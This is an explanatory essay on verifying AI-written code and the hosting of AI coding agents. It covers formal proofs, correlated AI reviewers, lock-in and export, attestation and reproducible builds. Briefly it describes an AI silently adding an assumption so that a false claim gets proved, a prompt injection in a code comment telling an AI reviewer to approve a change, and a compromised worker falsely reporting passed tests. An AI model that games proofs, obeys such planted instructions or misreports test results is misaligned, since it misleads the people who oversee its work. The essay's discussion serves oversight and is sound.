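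This is a big advantage at scale. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the enormous human effort that such proofs used to take. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq, in a project that Anthropic announced in October 2026. People won't read that many lines, but they don't need to if the checker works.

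Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of software that other programs reuse. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are more than a trillion trillion that are just ten bytes long. Claude's proofs cover all inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

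EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 small test programs built from the libraries will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of their built-in checks. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs also rest on assumptions. Anthropic and Theorem described each program as doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor running Linux. If the real processor or operating system differs from this description, the guarantee may not hold. The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use. Where Claude had to fix a bug to finish a proof, it covers only the repaired version.

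The choice of RISC-V is a limitation because most servers use other processors, but the limitation may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering the complete run of a program on x86, a much more widely used design. Like Anthropic's proofs, it applies to the compiled program, which is the version the computer runs, so there is no need to trust the compiler that translates the source code.

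A more lasting limit is that these proofs don't show that the libraries do what they are supposed to do. A billing program that never crashes can still charge people after 20 days. Experts spent years proving that the roughly 8,700 lines of seL4, an operating system core, do exactly what a full specification requires. Claude's few weeks of work covered far more software but proved much less about each piece.

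### Who checks the specification

A full specification of the late charge might require the program to add 2% to an invoice if, and only if, the invoice is more than 30 days overdue. A proof that the code meets this specification would rule out both the 20-day mistake and any secret exception for one customer, which no ordinary amount of testing could do. A person would still need to read the specification, but a manager who knows the contract could check this one sentence more easily than several hundred lines of code.

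In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain what can go wrong at this point. They work for a verification company, so they have a reason to stress the difficulties, but their examples are convincing. In one test, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's description passed every check, but it essentially reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real program.

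Another example shows how a checked proof can support a false claim. Researchers gave an AI the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI translated the claim into formal language but, without saying so, required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the checker would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

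The billing program could have the same problem. If the specification covered only invoices that were both overdue and not yet due, no invoice could fit it, and the AI could prove anything about late charges. The checker would accept these proofs even though it was working correctly, so somebody has to check that the specification describes real invoices.

In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct had human reviewers compare each formal statement with its English version, while Claude produced the proofs with little help. The company found it harder to write the definitions that everything else depended on than to get the proofs. The exercise also uncovered an error in 30 pages of Succinct's own mathematics.

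Even a good proof covers only part of a system. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, large proved components stayed free of bugs while faults kept appearing in the unproved code around them. Developers and users often found these faults through manual review and testing. *log who watches the watchers* describes a similar case, in which ten agents wrote a compression library and proved it correct. The bugs were in the code that read archive files, which had no proof, and in the underlying software that every such proof assumes is correct. Proofs seem to work very well where people apply them, which is a reason to extend them, but there is still reason for people to read the code that proofs don't cover.

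### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Suppose the contract defines an invoice as late "after 30 days" without specifying whether to count from the day the company sends it or the day payment is due, and the agent writing the code picks the wrong date. If the same model then reviews the code, it may well interpret the contract the same way and miss the mistake. Its tests will probably contain the mistake too.

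In a hypothetical example, 50 out of 1,000 changes are faulty. An AI reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the author's catches 70% of the faults and misses 15. Another, which shares many of the author's misunderstandings, catches only 20% and misses 40. A team using the second reviewer would ship nearly three times as many faults as a team using the first, although both could truthfully say that an AI had reviewed every change.

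Another review helps only if the new reviewer misses different faults. A second unrelated reviewer that also caught 70% would reduce the 15 remaining faults to four or five. If the reviewer that shares the author's mistakes ran again, almost all of the 40 might remain. A general benchmark could easily hide this difference, because both reviewers might catch 70% of the faults in code written by people. A customer would have to test them on faults made by the model that writes the customer's code.

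Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the kind of flaw it tends to produce, and suggests requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree. Martin already uses different models because he thinks they share fewer blind spots. This is plausible, but neither of them measures how much the models' errors overlap, and it matters a great deal whether the overlap is closer to 20% or 70%. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. That is some evidence that AI can check AI, but it doesn't show how many of the misses came from shared mistakes.

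People share blind spots too. Two colleagues who misremember the contract the same way will both approve the wrong charge. Using a different AI model doesn't help either if the requirement itself is wrong, which is why Martin won't let agents write the requirements.

### Who chooses and runs the checker

A provider that supplies the coding agent and hosts the result may also supply the reviewer. Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues note that automated reviewers often come from the same provider as the code. That provider then chooses the reviewer's model, writes its instructions, and decides how serious a problem must be to block a change. Even without bad faith, a provider that wants happy customers may end up with a lenient reviewer, because customers notice blocked changes immediately and missed bugs much later, if at all.

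Customers can use a rival's model to check the code when it arrives in their own repository, as it does with Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web. They can have Claude review what Codex wrote, or the reverse, and choose the instructions and the threshold. This costs little compared with an engineer's time, and the provider that wrote the code has no control over the result.

But rival models have probably learned from much of the same public code, so their errors may still overlap. An attacker can also hide instructions in a comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. And if the two models disagree, a customer who can't read code has no good way to decide between them.

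Proofs are better in this respect because it doesn't matter who wrote them. Anyone with the program, the specification and the proof can run the checker on their own computer. Anthropic is publishing some of its proofs, along with trusted components that it hadn't released before, and has invited others to verify the work. However, a customer who checks a proof still doesn't know whether the provider's server is running the same program.

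A rival's model can review only the code that the customer can give it. Base44's free plan doesn't let customers download their code, and even with a paid plan that does, no outside reviewer, human or AI, can check the parts that stay on Base44's servers.

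## The case for code that outsiders can read and move

Critics of provider hosting want customers to be able to read the source code, the data and the history of the work, and to move them elsewhere. Even honest providers make mistakes, and if a provider holds everything, nobody else is well placed to find them.

Suppose the billing program runs on its provider's servers and a client complains about a late charge. The provider's AI wrote the rule, the provider's AI reviewer approved it, and now the provider's support agent reads the logs and replies that the charge was correct. All three may have made the same 20-day mistake, and only the provider can check. If it reports no error, the client can't tell whether it missed the mistake or chose not to mention it.

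"Only" is a little too strong, because the client has the invoice and can count the days. But an outsider usually needs the code, the stored data or the session record to find faults that don't show up on an invoice, such as one that lets other clients see this client's bank details.

An outsider with a copy of the code can read it to find the 20-day rule and run it on the same invoices the hosted program processed. If the copy adds 38 late charges and the hosted program added 41, the servers are running different code or using different data, and the provider should explain the difference. If both add 41, the rule may still be wrong, because a copy has the same bugs as the original.

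### Stallman on servers and Thompson on compilers

Stallman's *Who does that server really serve?* makes a similar argument about online services in general. Stallman founded the free software movement, which holds that people should be free to run, study, change and share the programs they use. Users of an ordinary closed program at least have the executable file, the version that a computer runs, and an expert can study that with some effort. People who do their computing on someone else's server don't have even that. The operator gets their data and can change the program without telling them. Publishing the server's source code doesn't solve this, because the users still don't control what the server runs.

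Stallman concludes that people should never do their own computing on someone else's server, though few critics of AI companies would go that far. His essay makes an exception for a rented server, which counts as the customer's own if the customer chooses its software. By this test, customers control a program that Codex writes for them and they run on a rented server, but not a Base44 application, even if they have downloaded its code, because Base44 chooses the software that runs behind it.

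The essay shows that a server's operator has a power that its users can't check. It doesn't show how often operators abuse this power, and it is about freedom more than safety. A small business could have no control over a server and still be safer using it than running its own.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why reading the source code may not be enough either. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that it added a secret password to Unix's login program when turning it into an executable. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it added both alterations to the new executable. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and someone could read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

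This is a problem for the critics too, because a customer who exports the billing program and reads all of it still relies on a compiler, an operating system and a processor that other people made. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't completely create yourself, which rules out nearly all software. But the lecture shows that such an attack is possible, not that it is common. Nobody hid the 20-day rule, and a careful reader would see it.

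In 2009 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed how to detect Thompson's attack with a second, unrelated compiler. The tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source, uses the resulting compiler to compile that source again, and compares the final executable with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source code, unless both compilers contain the same attack. The tester needs both the source and the executable, so Thompson's attack is a reason to give outsiders more access.

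### Services that change after approval

Even if a customer checks a hosted application thoroughly before launch, the provider can change it afterwards. Anthropic gives this as a reason to be wary of other companies' remote tools.

Harmless-looking changes can cause errors too. According to Base44's *Managing your app data*, since November 27, 2025 an application can fetch at most 5,000 records in one request. Suppose the billing program used to fetch all 6,200 unpaid invoices in one request every night. After the change, it might retrieve only 5,000 and never add a late charge to the other 1,200. The program's code would not have changed, and a reviewer who approved it in October 2025 would have been right at the time.

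Base44 introduced the limit to keep its service fast and reliable, and advised customers to check that their applications still worked. This seems reasonable, but it means a customer can't approve a hosted application once and assume it will stay the same. Customers who run their own database also have to update it, but they can choose when and test the new version first.

### Why it helps to be able to leave

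Suppose a customer asks for the full record of what the agent did, and moving to another provider would cost $30,000. The provider can safely refuse, because few customers would leave over a missing record at that price. If moving cost $500, refusing might lose the provider the account. An easy exit therefore helps even customers who stay. Without an easy exit, a contract may not be enough. Stallman points out that a contract is "no protection unless you could detect a breach" and could really sue.

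Competition for new customers can also push providers to make leaving easier. Kim (2026) recalls in *Lovable Cloud to Supabase* that the official way to leave Lovable used to involve exporting tables one at a time and asking every user to reset their password. Lovable now exports the whole database, including password hashes, the scrambled versions that let a server check a password without storing it. Kim's company offers a free migration tool and sells email software that works with the new database, so it has a reason to stress the gaps that remain. But Lovable's documentation lists most of the same gaps. Lovable says it designs its product so that customers are never locked in, and it invites them to test this by deploying a copy elsewhere before they commit.

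### What ties a customer to a provider

Source code is usually the easiest part to move off a platform. Lovable syncs it to an outside repository on every plan, while Base44 requires its Builder plan or higher. Base44's repository also leaves out versions from before the customer connected GitHub, so an outsider may not be able to find out when the 20-day rule first appeared. Developers can use Base44's tools to run a local copy of the server side for development, but they have to log in to Base44 first.

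The database is harder to move than the code. Lovable and Replit use PostgreSQL, an open-source database that many companies host, so a customer can move the whole database with standard tools. Base44 exports one table at a time as a spreadsheet file, which doesn't include the rules about who may see each record. On its more expensive plans, Base44 also makes automatic backups that customers can download.

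Login systems can also tie an application's users to the provider. With Replit's login system, everyone who signs in to the billing application has a Replit account. Replit also offers separate accounts for the application through a company called Clerk, and can move existing users to them automatically. But Replit creates and manages the Clerk system, and only Replit's Pro and Enterprise customers can open Clerk's own dashboard.

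Hosting settings are small and easy to forget. They include the keys for outside services, the schedule for automatic jobs, and the addresses Google returns people to after they sign in. An address ending in lovable.app stays with Lovable when the app moves, and Superblocks' *Replit Migration* notes the same of replit.app. A company that has printed such an address on its invoices will have to tell its clients about the new one.

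Coding agents add three more things to move: the standing instructions that a customer writes (such as "ask before you change a fee"), the instructions that the provider builds into its harness, and the agent itself. Customers can keep a copy of their own instructions, but not of the provider's. Lovable doesn't let customers run its agent themselves, so a customer who leaves completely needs another agent, or a programmer, to maintain the application.

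Agent memory is the notes an agent saves for later sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes these notes as files that developers can export, with a log of which session each one came from. If the agent had wrongly noted that the contract allows a charge after 20 days, the log could help somebody trace the mistake. Another company's model could read the same files, though it might not use them as well. Anthropic's *Memory Stores* warns that nobody can retrieve a deleted store or its past versions.

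The third is the session record. Anthropic keeps Managed Agents transcripts until the customer deletes them, but a customer who may need them as evidence should save copies regularly, because anyone relying on a record that only the provider holds has to trust the provider.

| | Lovable | Replit | Base44 | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source code** | Yes, on every plan | Yes, though an administrator can ban ZIP downloads | Yes, on the Builder plan and above | Yes, if the agent pushes it to a repository or saves it as an output file |
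| **Database** | Whole database, with size limits | Whole database, with standard tools | One table at a time | Not part of the service |
| **Users' logins** | Accounts and password hashes | User records, but not Replit sign-in | User profiles, but not passwords | Not part of the service |
| **Keys and hosting settings** | Set up again by hand | Set up again by hand | Set up again by hand | The customer can reuse its own settings, but has to adapt them |
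| **History of the work** | Changes to the code | Changes to the code, if the copy includes them | Changes to the code since the customer connected GitHub | Full event history and memory files |

### Moving one small application

Suppose the billing application runs on Lovable. It stores 3,000 invoices with a PDF of each, and 60 clients sign in with a password or through Google. It also has a key for a payment service, a nightly job that adds late charges, and an AI feature that drafts reminders. The owner wants to move it to their own account with Supabase, which hosts the same kind of open-source database and login software that Lovable uses.

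The owner syncs the code to GitHub and runs it on a laptop to see what it needs. They create a Supabase project and use files from the repository to build the empty tables. Then they request a database export from Lovable. The export arrives as a compressed backup that only PostgreSQL's command-line tools can restore, so an owner who has never programmed will probably need help.

Once the data is in place, all clients have to sign in again, but they can use their old passwords. The owner still has to set up Google sign-in, copy the PDFs, enter the payment key and deploy the server code.

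If the nightly job starts on the new system while the old one is still running, both might charge the same clients. The AI reminders will keep running through Lovable and using the owner's credits until someone connects them to another AI service.

Clients can keep using the old application while the owner tests the new one. For the final switch, the owner stops all changes, exports the data again, restores it on the new host and points the company's web address there. Lovable allows one export every 24 hours, so an owner who ran a test export in the morning can't switch that afternoon. With so little data, the interruption should be short. Replit expects 15 to 60 minutes offline for a comparable copy between two of its own accounts.

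Leaving Base44 would take much more work. *How to Export Base44 Data* (Kim, 2026) describes the same company's free tool, which copies all the tables at once but leaves behind passwords, uploaded files, automations and the functions that run on Base44's servers. The owner would therefore have to rebuild the nightly job, and the new version could get the late-charge rule wrong even if the old one had it right.

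Exporting also creates risks. The backup contains every client's details, and Replit advises owners to delete it from their devices after the move. This is one reason a company might stop its employees from downloading projects, although Replit acknowledges that people can still take code out in other ways despite its ban on ZIP exports.

### When a provider fails

Customers may also have to move at short notice. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI and human developers to build applications for customers, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings after a lender had taken most of its remaining cash. The company had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft, so a customer could easily have thought it was safe.

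There seems to be no reliable public count of how many Builder.ai customers recovered a working application. Their chances must have depended largely on whether they already had recent copies of their code and database. Customers who did could hire another developer and start again, while those whose only copy was in Builder.ai's cloud account needed help from the people winding up the company, or from cloud companies to which it owed large sums.

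Owning the code is much less useful than having a copy of it. Under Lovable's terms, customers own what they create, but ownership won't get them the code if nobody is left at the company to send it. Lovable also saves each database export in the project's own storage, so a customer who never downloads the backup could lose it along with the original database.

Large companies sometimes pay for software escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. A small customer can get much of the same protection from a synced repository and a monthly database export. The customer could still lose up to a month of invoices, and would need to restore one of the backups to know that it works.

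### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers a right to switch between "data processing services" (roughly, cloud services). It covers providers that serve customers in the EU, wherever they are based. A provider can require at most two months' notice before a switch starts. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

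Providers may charge for the switch only what it costs them, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for it at all. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some contracts made before the Act applied, including some with smaller providers, so customers with older contracts should check which rules cover them.

The definition seems broad enough to include Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Claude Managed Agents, since they all offer computing on shared machines that customers can start and stop on demand. The Act makes exceptions for services that a provider has mostly custom-built for one customer, and for test versions. The first exception probably doesn't apply to an app builder, because the service is a standard product even though each application built with it may be unique. The second might matter for Managed Agents, which is still in beta, though customers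 already use it for real work.

Even where the Act applies, it may help customers less than they hope. Companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Other providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and export the customer's data in a common, machine-readable format. They don't have to hand over their trade secrets or build new technology. Base44 would probably have to export the invoices, but not the server software that makes the billing program work.

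The Act defines exportable data to include data that the customer's use of the service helps to generate. This might cover session records, but a provider could argue that parts of them reveal trade secrets. The right to switch also doesn't let a customer inspect the code on the provider's servers. Separate rules on access and audit cover that.

### Replies to the critics

Most customers wouldn't read their code even if they had it. This matters less for popular open-source software, because one careful reader can protect thousands of other users. But a billing application built for one company has no other users, so if the company doesn't read the code, probably nobody will. The option to export code should therefore not be counted as review.

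If outsiders can read its code, a company can bring in a reader or a rival's AI model to review it when needed, such as before launch or after a dispute with a client. Companies keep receipts for similar reasons, though hardly anybody looks at them until an auditor asks.

Another objection is that exported code may be useless without the services it depends on. This is a serious problem for customers who rely on exports as a way to leave. Lovable supports moving its server side only to Supabase's software, and customers who want plain PostgreSQL have to build replacements for the other parts themselves. A provider can truthfully advertise that customers own and can download their code even if few of them could run it. A better test of an export is whether someone outside the company has restored an application from it and used it. The objection is much weaker against reading the code, because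 a reader can find the 20-day rule in a program that won't start.

Leaving a provider can also make an application less safe, because a small business may handle updates, backups and monitoring worse than the provider did. For many customers, the best choice may be to stay with a competent host and keep their own up-to-date copies of the code, perhaps with an attestation that the host is running the same code.

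The last reply is that AI has made code easy to replace, so there is little reason to fight over an old billing program if an agent can rebuild it in an afternoon. Kim partly agrees, saying that people can rewrite their code in a weekend but not their customers' data. As models improve, a provider's customers should therefore probably worry less about exporting code and more about exporting data. The old code still has some value because it may be the only complete description of what the program does, including an exception that somebody agreed to over the phone two years ago.

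Because models make code easy to rewrite, customers also have a new way to check a provider. They could give the contract to another company's model, have it write the late-charge rule from scratch, run the new program on their exported invoices, and compare the charges. If the new program used 30 days, the comparison would identify every client that the hosted program had charged too early, and nobody would have to read either program. This check would miss the mistake if both models misread the contract in the same way. Customers also couldn't run it if the provider didn't let them export the invoices with their dates and charges.

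## The case for provider hosting with outside verification

Comparing the hosted program's charges with those of a second program can reveal a mistake, but the customer has to build and run that program. As a compromise, the customer can leave the work on professionally managed machines and ask for evidence about those machines that the provider couldn't simply make up.

Suppose a client disputes a late charge in March, and the company wants to know whether its agent shortened the deadline from 30 days to 20 in February. To avoid relying on the provider's record alone, the company could run part of the system itself and keep its own logs. Or the provider could use hardware that signs a statement about the software it is running, and outsiders could check that statement.

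### Three ways to run Claude Managed Agents

In the standard version of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs everything, and the event history that customers can fetch comes from Anthropic's database. Any event that Anthropic failed to record would be missing from that history, and customers have no firewall logs of their own to compare it with.

A second version lets customers run the sandbox, and KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) dates it to May. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a program called a worker, which the customer keeps running on its own machine and which collects jobs from a queue at Anthropic. Claude still runs at Anthropic. When it issues a command, the worker runs it and sends back the output. The repository stays with the customer, but if the agent opens the file containing the late-charge rule, the text of that file goes to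 Anthropic.

The company can now have two records, one controlled by Anthropic and one by the company, so neither party could alter both. Anthropic's record shows which commands Claude requested and the results it received. The company can log which commands its worker ran and, at its firewall, which addresses the sandbox contacted. If the worker's log shows an edit to the late-charge rule in February and Anthropic's record doesn't, one of the records is wrong.

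According to its *Security model*, however, Anthropic doesn't inspect a customer's sandbox and couldn't detect tampering with the software in it. A compromised worker could report that the tests passed without running them, and Anthropic would store the false result. The firewall log also has gaps, because Anthropic's servers presumably make the connections to public tools that a customer attaches through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside services.

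In the third version, the customer runs the whole service, including the server, its database and the workers, and keeps the credentials and the session record. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced it on November 12 as a private beta, open only to approved customers. KIberblick reports from the documentation that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

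The model still runs elsewhere. The customer can send requests to Anthropic or to a large cloud company that offers Claude, either directly or through its own gateway. Each request includes the conversation so far, with the contents of any files the agent has read. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, points out that a list of allowed addresses limits where the agent can connect, but not what data is sent to the model.

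With full self-hosting, the company can answer its question about February, but the client may not be satisfied, because the company now holds the only full record and could edit or delete it. One solution is for the company to send a live copy of the record to an outside auditor. The service can export its log of the agent's steps in a standard monitoring format, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*.

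Anthropic may also have its own record of a session. When a self-hosted server uses Anthropic's interface directly, every request carries identification numbers for the session, the agent and the environment, and customers can't turn this off. Vonk treats these numbers as a privacy matter because they let Anthropic attribute usage. They could also help an investigator. If the company had deleted a February session, Anthropic might still be able to confirm that it had existed.

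### OpenAI's agents on other companies' machines

OpenAI offers something close to Anthropic's second version. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI runs the Codex harness and the customer runs a program that carries out the harness's commands. The customer can run this program on a laptop or at one of ten outside companies for which OpenAI provides guides, including Cloudflare and Oracle. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI maintains the session, while the customer must start and stop the machine and save any files worth keeping.

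OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, divides the work the other way. The customer's own application runs the harness, and an outside company can supply the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends this separation partly because the application can then keep audit logs and human approvals outside the container where the agent's code runs. The customer therefore holds the session record without running the sandbox.

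The toolkit also makes it easier to change sandbox companies. A developer lists the files, repositories and settings that a new workspace should start with, and can reuse that list with another company. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agents SDK Harness and Portable Sandbox Manifests* (2026) dates this feature to April. The list covers only the workspace, so the customer may still depend on OpenAI for the model.

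| Arrangement | Code and files | Session record | Network logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, all at Anthropic | Anthropic's sandbox, and the customer's repository after a push | Anthropic; the customer can fetch it | Anthropic, if it keeps them |
| Claude Managed Agents, customer's sandbox | Customer, but Anthropic receives what the agent reads | Anthropic; the customer can also log its worker | Customer, for the sandbox's own traffic |
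| Claude Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | Customer, but the model's host receives what the agent reads | Customer | Customer |
| OpenAI's hosted harness, customer's sandbox | Customer or its sandbox company, but OpenAI receives what the agent reads | OpenAI | Customer or its sandbox company |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK, outside sandbox | Sandbox company, but the model's host receives what the agent reads | Customer's application | Sandbox company; the customer's access depends on its service |

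A separate sandbox company can provide useful evidence of what an agent did, since it has little reason to hide a mistake by another company's agent. Cloudflare, for example, lets customers run their own code on each request that leaves the sandbox, so they could record every address the agent contacts in a log that the AI provider doesn't control.

Customers who leave their data at Anthropic can get more limited outside evidence by holding the encryption key themselves. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the key is kept in the customer's account with a cloud company, whose audit logs record each operation Anthropic performs with it. The logs show that Anthropic's systems used the key, but not what they did with the data afterwards. The arrangement doesn't cover data stored before the customer turned it on.

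### What self-hosting costs

Even a customer that runs only the sandbox has some work to do. Anthropic's interface rejects any session set up to attach a repository or file to a customer's sandbox, so the customer has to load the billing program. The customer also has to set the firewall rules, because without them a compromised command could contact any address.

Customers who run the whole service themselves lose more. KIberblick lists scheduled jobs, automatic notifications to other programs, and the ready-made skills for Word, Excel and PDF files among the missing features. These customers can't bring over existing agents or sessions, and they need a separate installation for each group of users they must keep apart. An accounting firm separating 40 clients would need 40 installations, whereas Anthropic's hosted service gives every session its own container.

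By default, if a safety filter refuses a request sent through Anthropic's interface, another Claude model, possibly a weaker one, may answer instead. Vonk notes that customers get no alert when this happens, though the session record shows the switch and they can turn the feature off. The server also doesn't delete old sessions by default. Customers may need someone on call as well. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The New Stack that customers get eight hours to act on a flagged safety risk in the software.

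Anthropic hasn't published a price for the self-hosted service. Claude Code has a similar option, and Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* strongly recommends the hosted version for most enterprises and tells the others to assign engineers to setup and maintenance. Anthropic benefits if customers stay on its servers, but the advice seems sound.

Some customers will still find it worthwhile to run the service themselves. For example, a business may have an agreement that Anthropic won't retain its requests. The agreement can't cover hosted Managed Agents, which stores transcripts until the customer deletes them, but it can cover a service the customer runs. A bank could justify employing several engineers to get that coverage. The owner of a small billing application probably couldn't, and needs verification that experts can do once for everybody.

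### How attestation works

Attestation lets outsiders check a machine that stays with the provider. The details vary, but it usually works like this:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and a certificate that identifies the processor as genuine. The machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to extract the key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware or its trusted start-up software computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. The resulting record is the measurement.
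3. The customer's device, called the client, sends the machine a random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the measurement and an encryption key. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement.
4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and looks for the measurement in a public list of approved versions.
5. If it finds a match, the client encrypts the data so that only the measured software can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

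The public list matters as much as the chip, because a provider that could show each customer a different list could give one of them a specially altered version of the software. Providers therefore use a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but reveals any attempt to change or remove an earlier entry.

Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data from a machine's operator, already included attestation when Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. Apple's system, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, became the model for using confidential computing in consumer AI. The phone sends a request only to servers whose measured software appears in Apple's public log. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, lets them run it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. iPhone owners who can't read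 code therefore benefit from the researchers' work.

Several AI services have since used the same idea. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp's AI features in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute for its Gemini models that November. Tinfoil, a start-up, runs openly available models on attested machines. Its client software compares each machine's measurement with a signed record of how GitHub built the published code.

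### Why agent sandboxes are harder to attest

Apple's servers run a fixed set of programs. They have no remote shell for typing commands, and they block code from outside the approved software. But a coding agent's sandbox has to run new code. A measurement taken at start-up might cover the operating system and the installed packages, but it wouldn't cover the late-charge rule the agent writes 20 minutes later.

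It would be more useful to attest the parts that stay the same during a session, such as the harness, the network proxy and the program that writes the session record. If an attested recorder also signed each event and linked it to the previous one, the company could tell whether somebody had removed an event from February. Judging by their guides, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent services don't seem to offer this. A customer with its own sandbox could run the worker on an attested machine from a cloud company, but the attestation wouldn't cover the harness.

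Attestation is also weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to forge attestations. They also showed that AMD's protections were vulnerable. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop such physical attacks, and the provider under scrutiny usually has physical access to the machines. For now, attestation is probably better at exposing mistakes and remote intruders than at stopping a provider determined to cheat.

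Confidential computing seems to reduce speed only slightly. In 2024 researchers at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested the protected mode of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. They found it slowed typical language model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. The slowdown could be different for a coding task that reads and writes many small files.

The changes to daily work may be a bigger burden. Engineers can't log in to a failed machine to see what went wrong, and every security fix needs a new entry in the public log before clients will accept it. Customers with strict lists of approved versions might refuse an urgent update until their own experts have examined it.

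### From the reviewed source to the running program

A measurement is just a string of characters, so to know what it means, the company has to connect it to source code that somebody has read. Suppose a colleague reads the billing program, finds the correct 30-day rule and approves that version. The provider then builds it, turning the source into the files that the server runs. A mistake or a deliberate change at this stage could put code on the server that differs from the approved version.

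A signed build record documents how a program was built. The best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021. The build service records which version of the source it used, how it built the program and the hash of the result. At SLSA's first level, the record doesn't have to be signed. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. The third also requires the service to keep builds separate and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts, so an agent that can edit those scripts can't forge the record.

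The company can check that the record names the version its reviewer approved. If the provider runs the build service, the company still relies on the provider for the record's accuracy, although the signature makes it hard for the provider to deny later that it issued the record. A record from an outside service is better evidence if the company trusts that service.

With a reproducible build, the company doesn't need to trust the build service, because anyone who starts from the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same files. To check the billing program, the company or a firm it hires would build the approved source on its own computer and compare the hash of the result with the hash in the attestation from the provider's server. If somebody had changed 30 to 20 after the review, the two hashes wouldn't match.

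The second hash has to come from the attestation, because a provider that told the company which hash it had deployed could report the correct hash while running another program. The comparison would also fail to detect Thompson's compiler attack if both sides used the altered compiler.

When the hashes differ, the cause may be harmless. Many build tools insert the time or the folder name into the program, and some process files in an unpredictable order. The project also has to fix the exact version of every package it uses, or the same source may later produce a different program. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked on this for more than a decade, and most, but not all, of its packages now build reproducibly. An agent could do much of this work for a small application, but the provider would still have to disclose its build tools and settings.

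### What a matching hash leaves open

If the agent mistakenly writes 20 days into the rule and nobody notices, the provider can still build the program reproducibly, sign the build record and run it on attested hardware. Every check will pass, because the checks give the company strong evidence of which program the server is running but don't test whether its rule is correct.

The program can also behave differently without any change to its code. If it reads the number of days from a database setting, an employee could change that setting from 30 to 20 without changing the program's hash. The measurement would have to cover the setting too, or the company would need a trustworthy log of changes to it.

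Base44's limit of 5,000 records per request is a similar problem, because Base44 changed its platform, not its customers' applications. An attestation that covered only the billing program would not have shown the change. One that also covered the platform would have shown a new measurement, but somebody would still have had to work out that the new version could skip 1,200 invoices.

None of these records can prove that anyone read the code. SLSA also has levels for how a team manages its source code, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to each change. The record can show that two accounts approved the late-charge rule even if neither person read the code.

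Attestation and reproducible builds are most valuable when someone has already checked the program well. If a colleague has read the code, or a formal proof shows that it follows the contract, these methods can show that the server is running that version and not a later one. Without them, the company could have a correct proof about a program that the provider no longer runs.

Even a measurement of secret software has some use. If Base44 attested its servers but didn't publish their code, customers couldn't tell from a measurement what the software did, but they could see when the measurement changed. A customer could then rerun a set of test invoices, including one that is 25 days overdue, and check whether the program adds a late charge.

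## Do people still review AI-written code, and what do they find?

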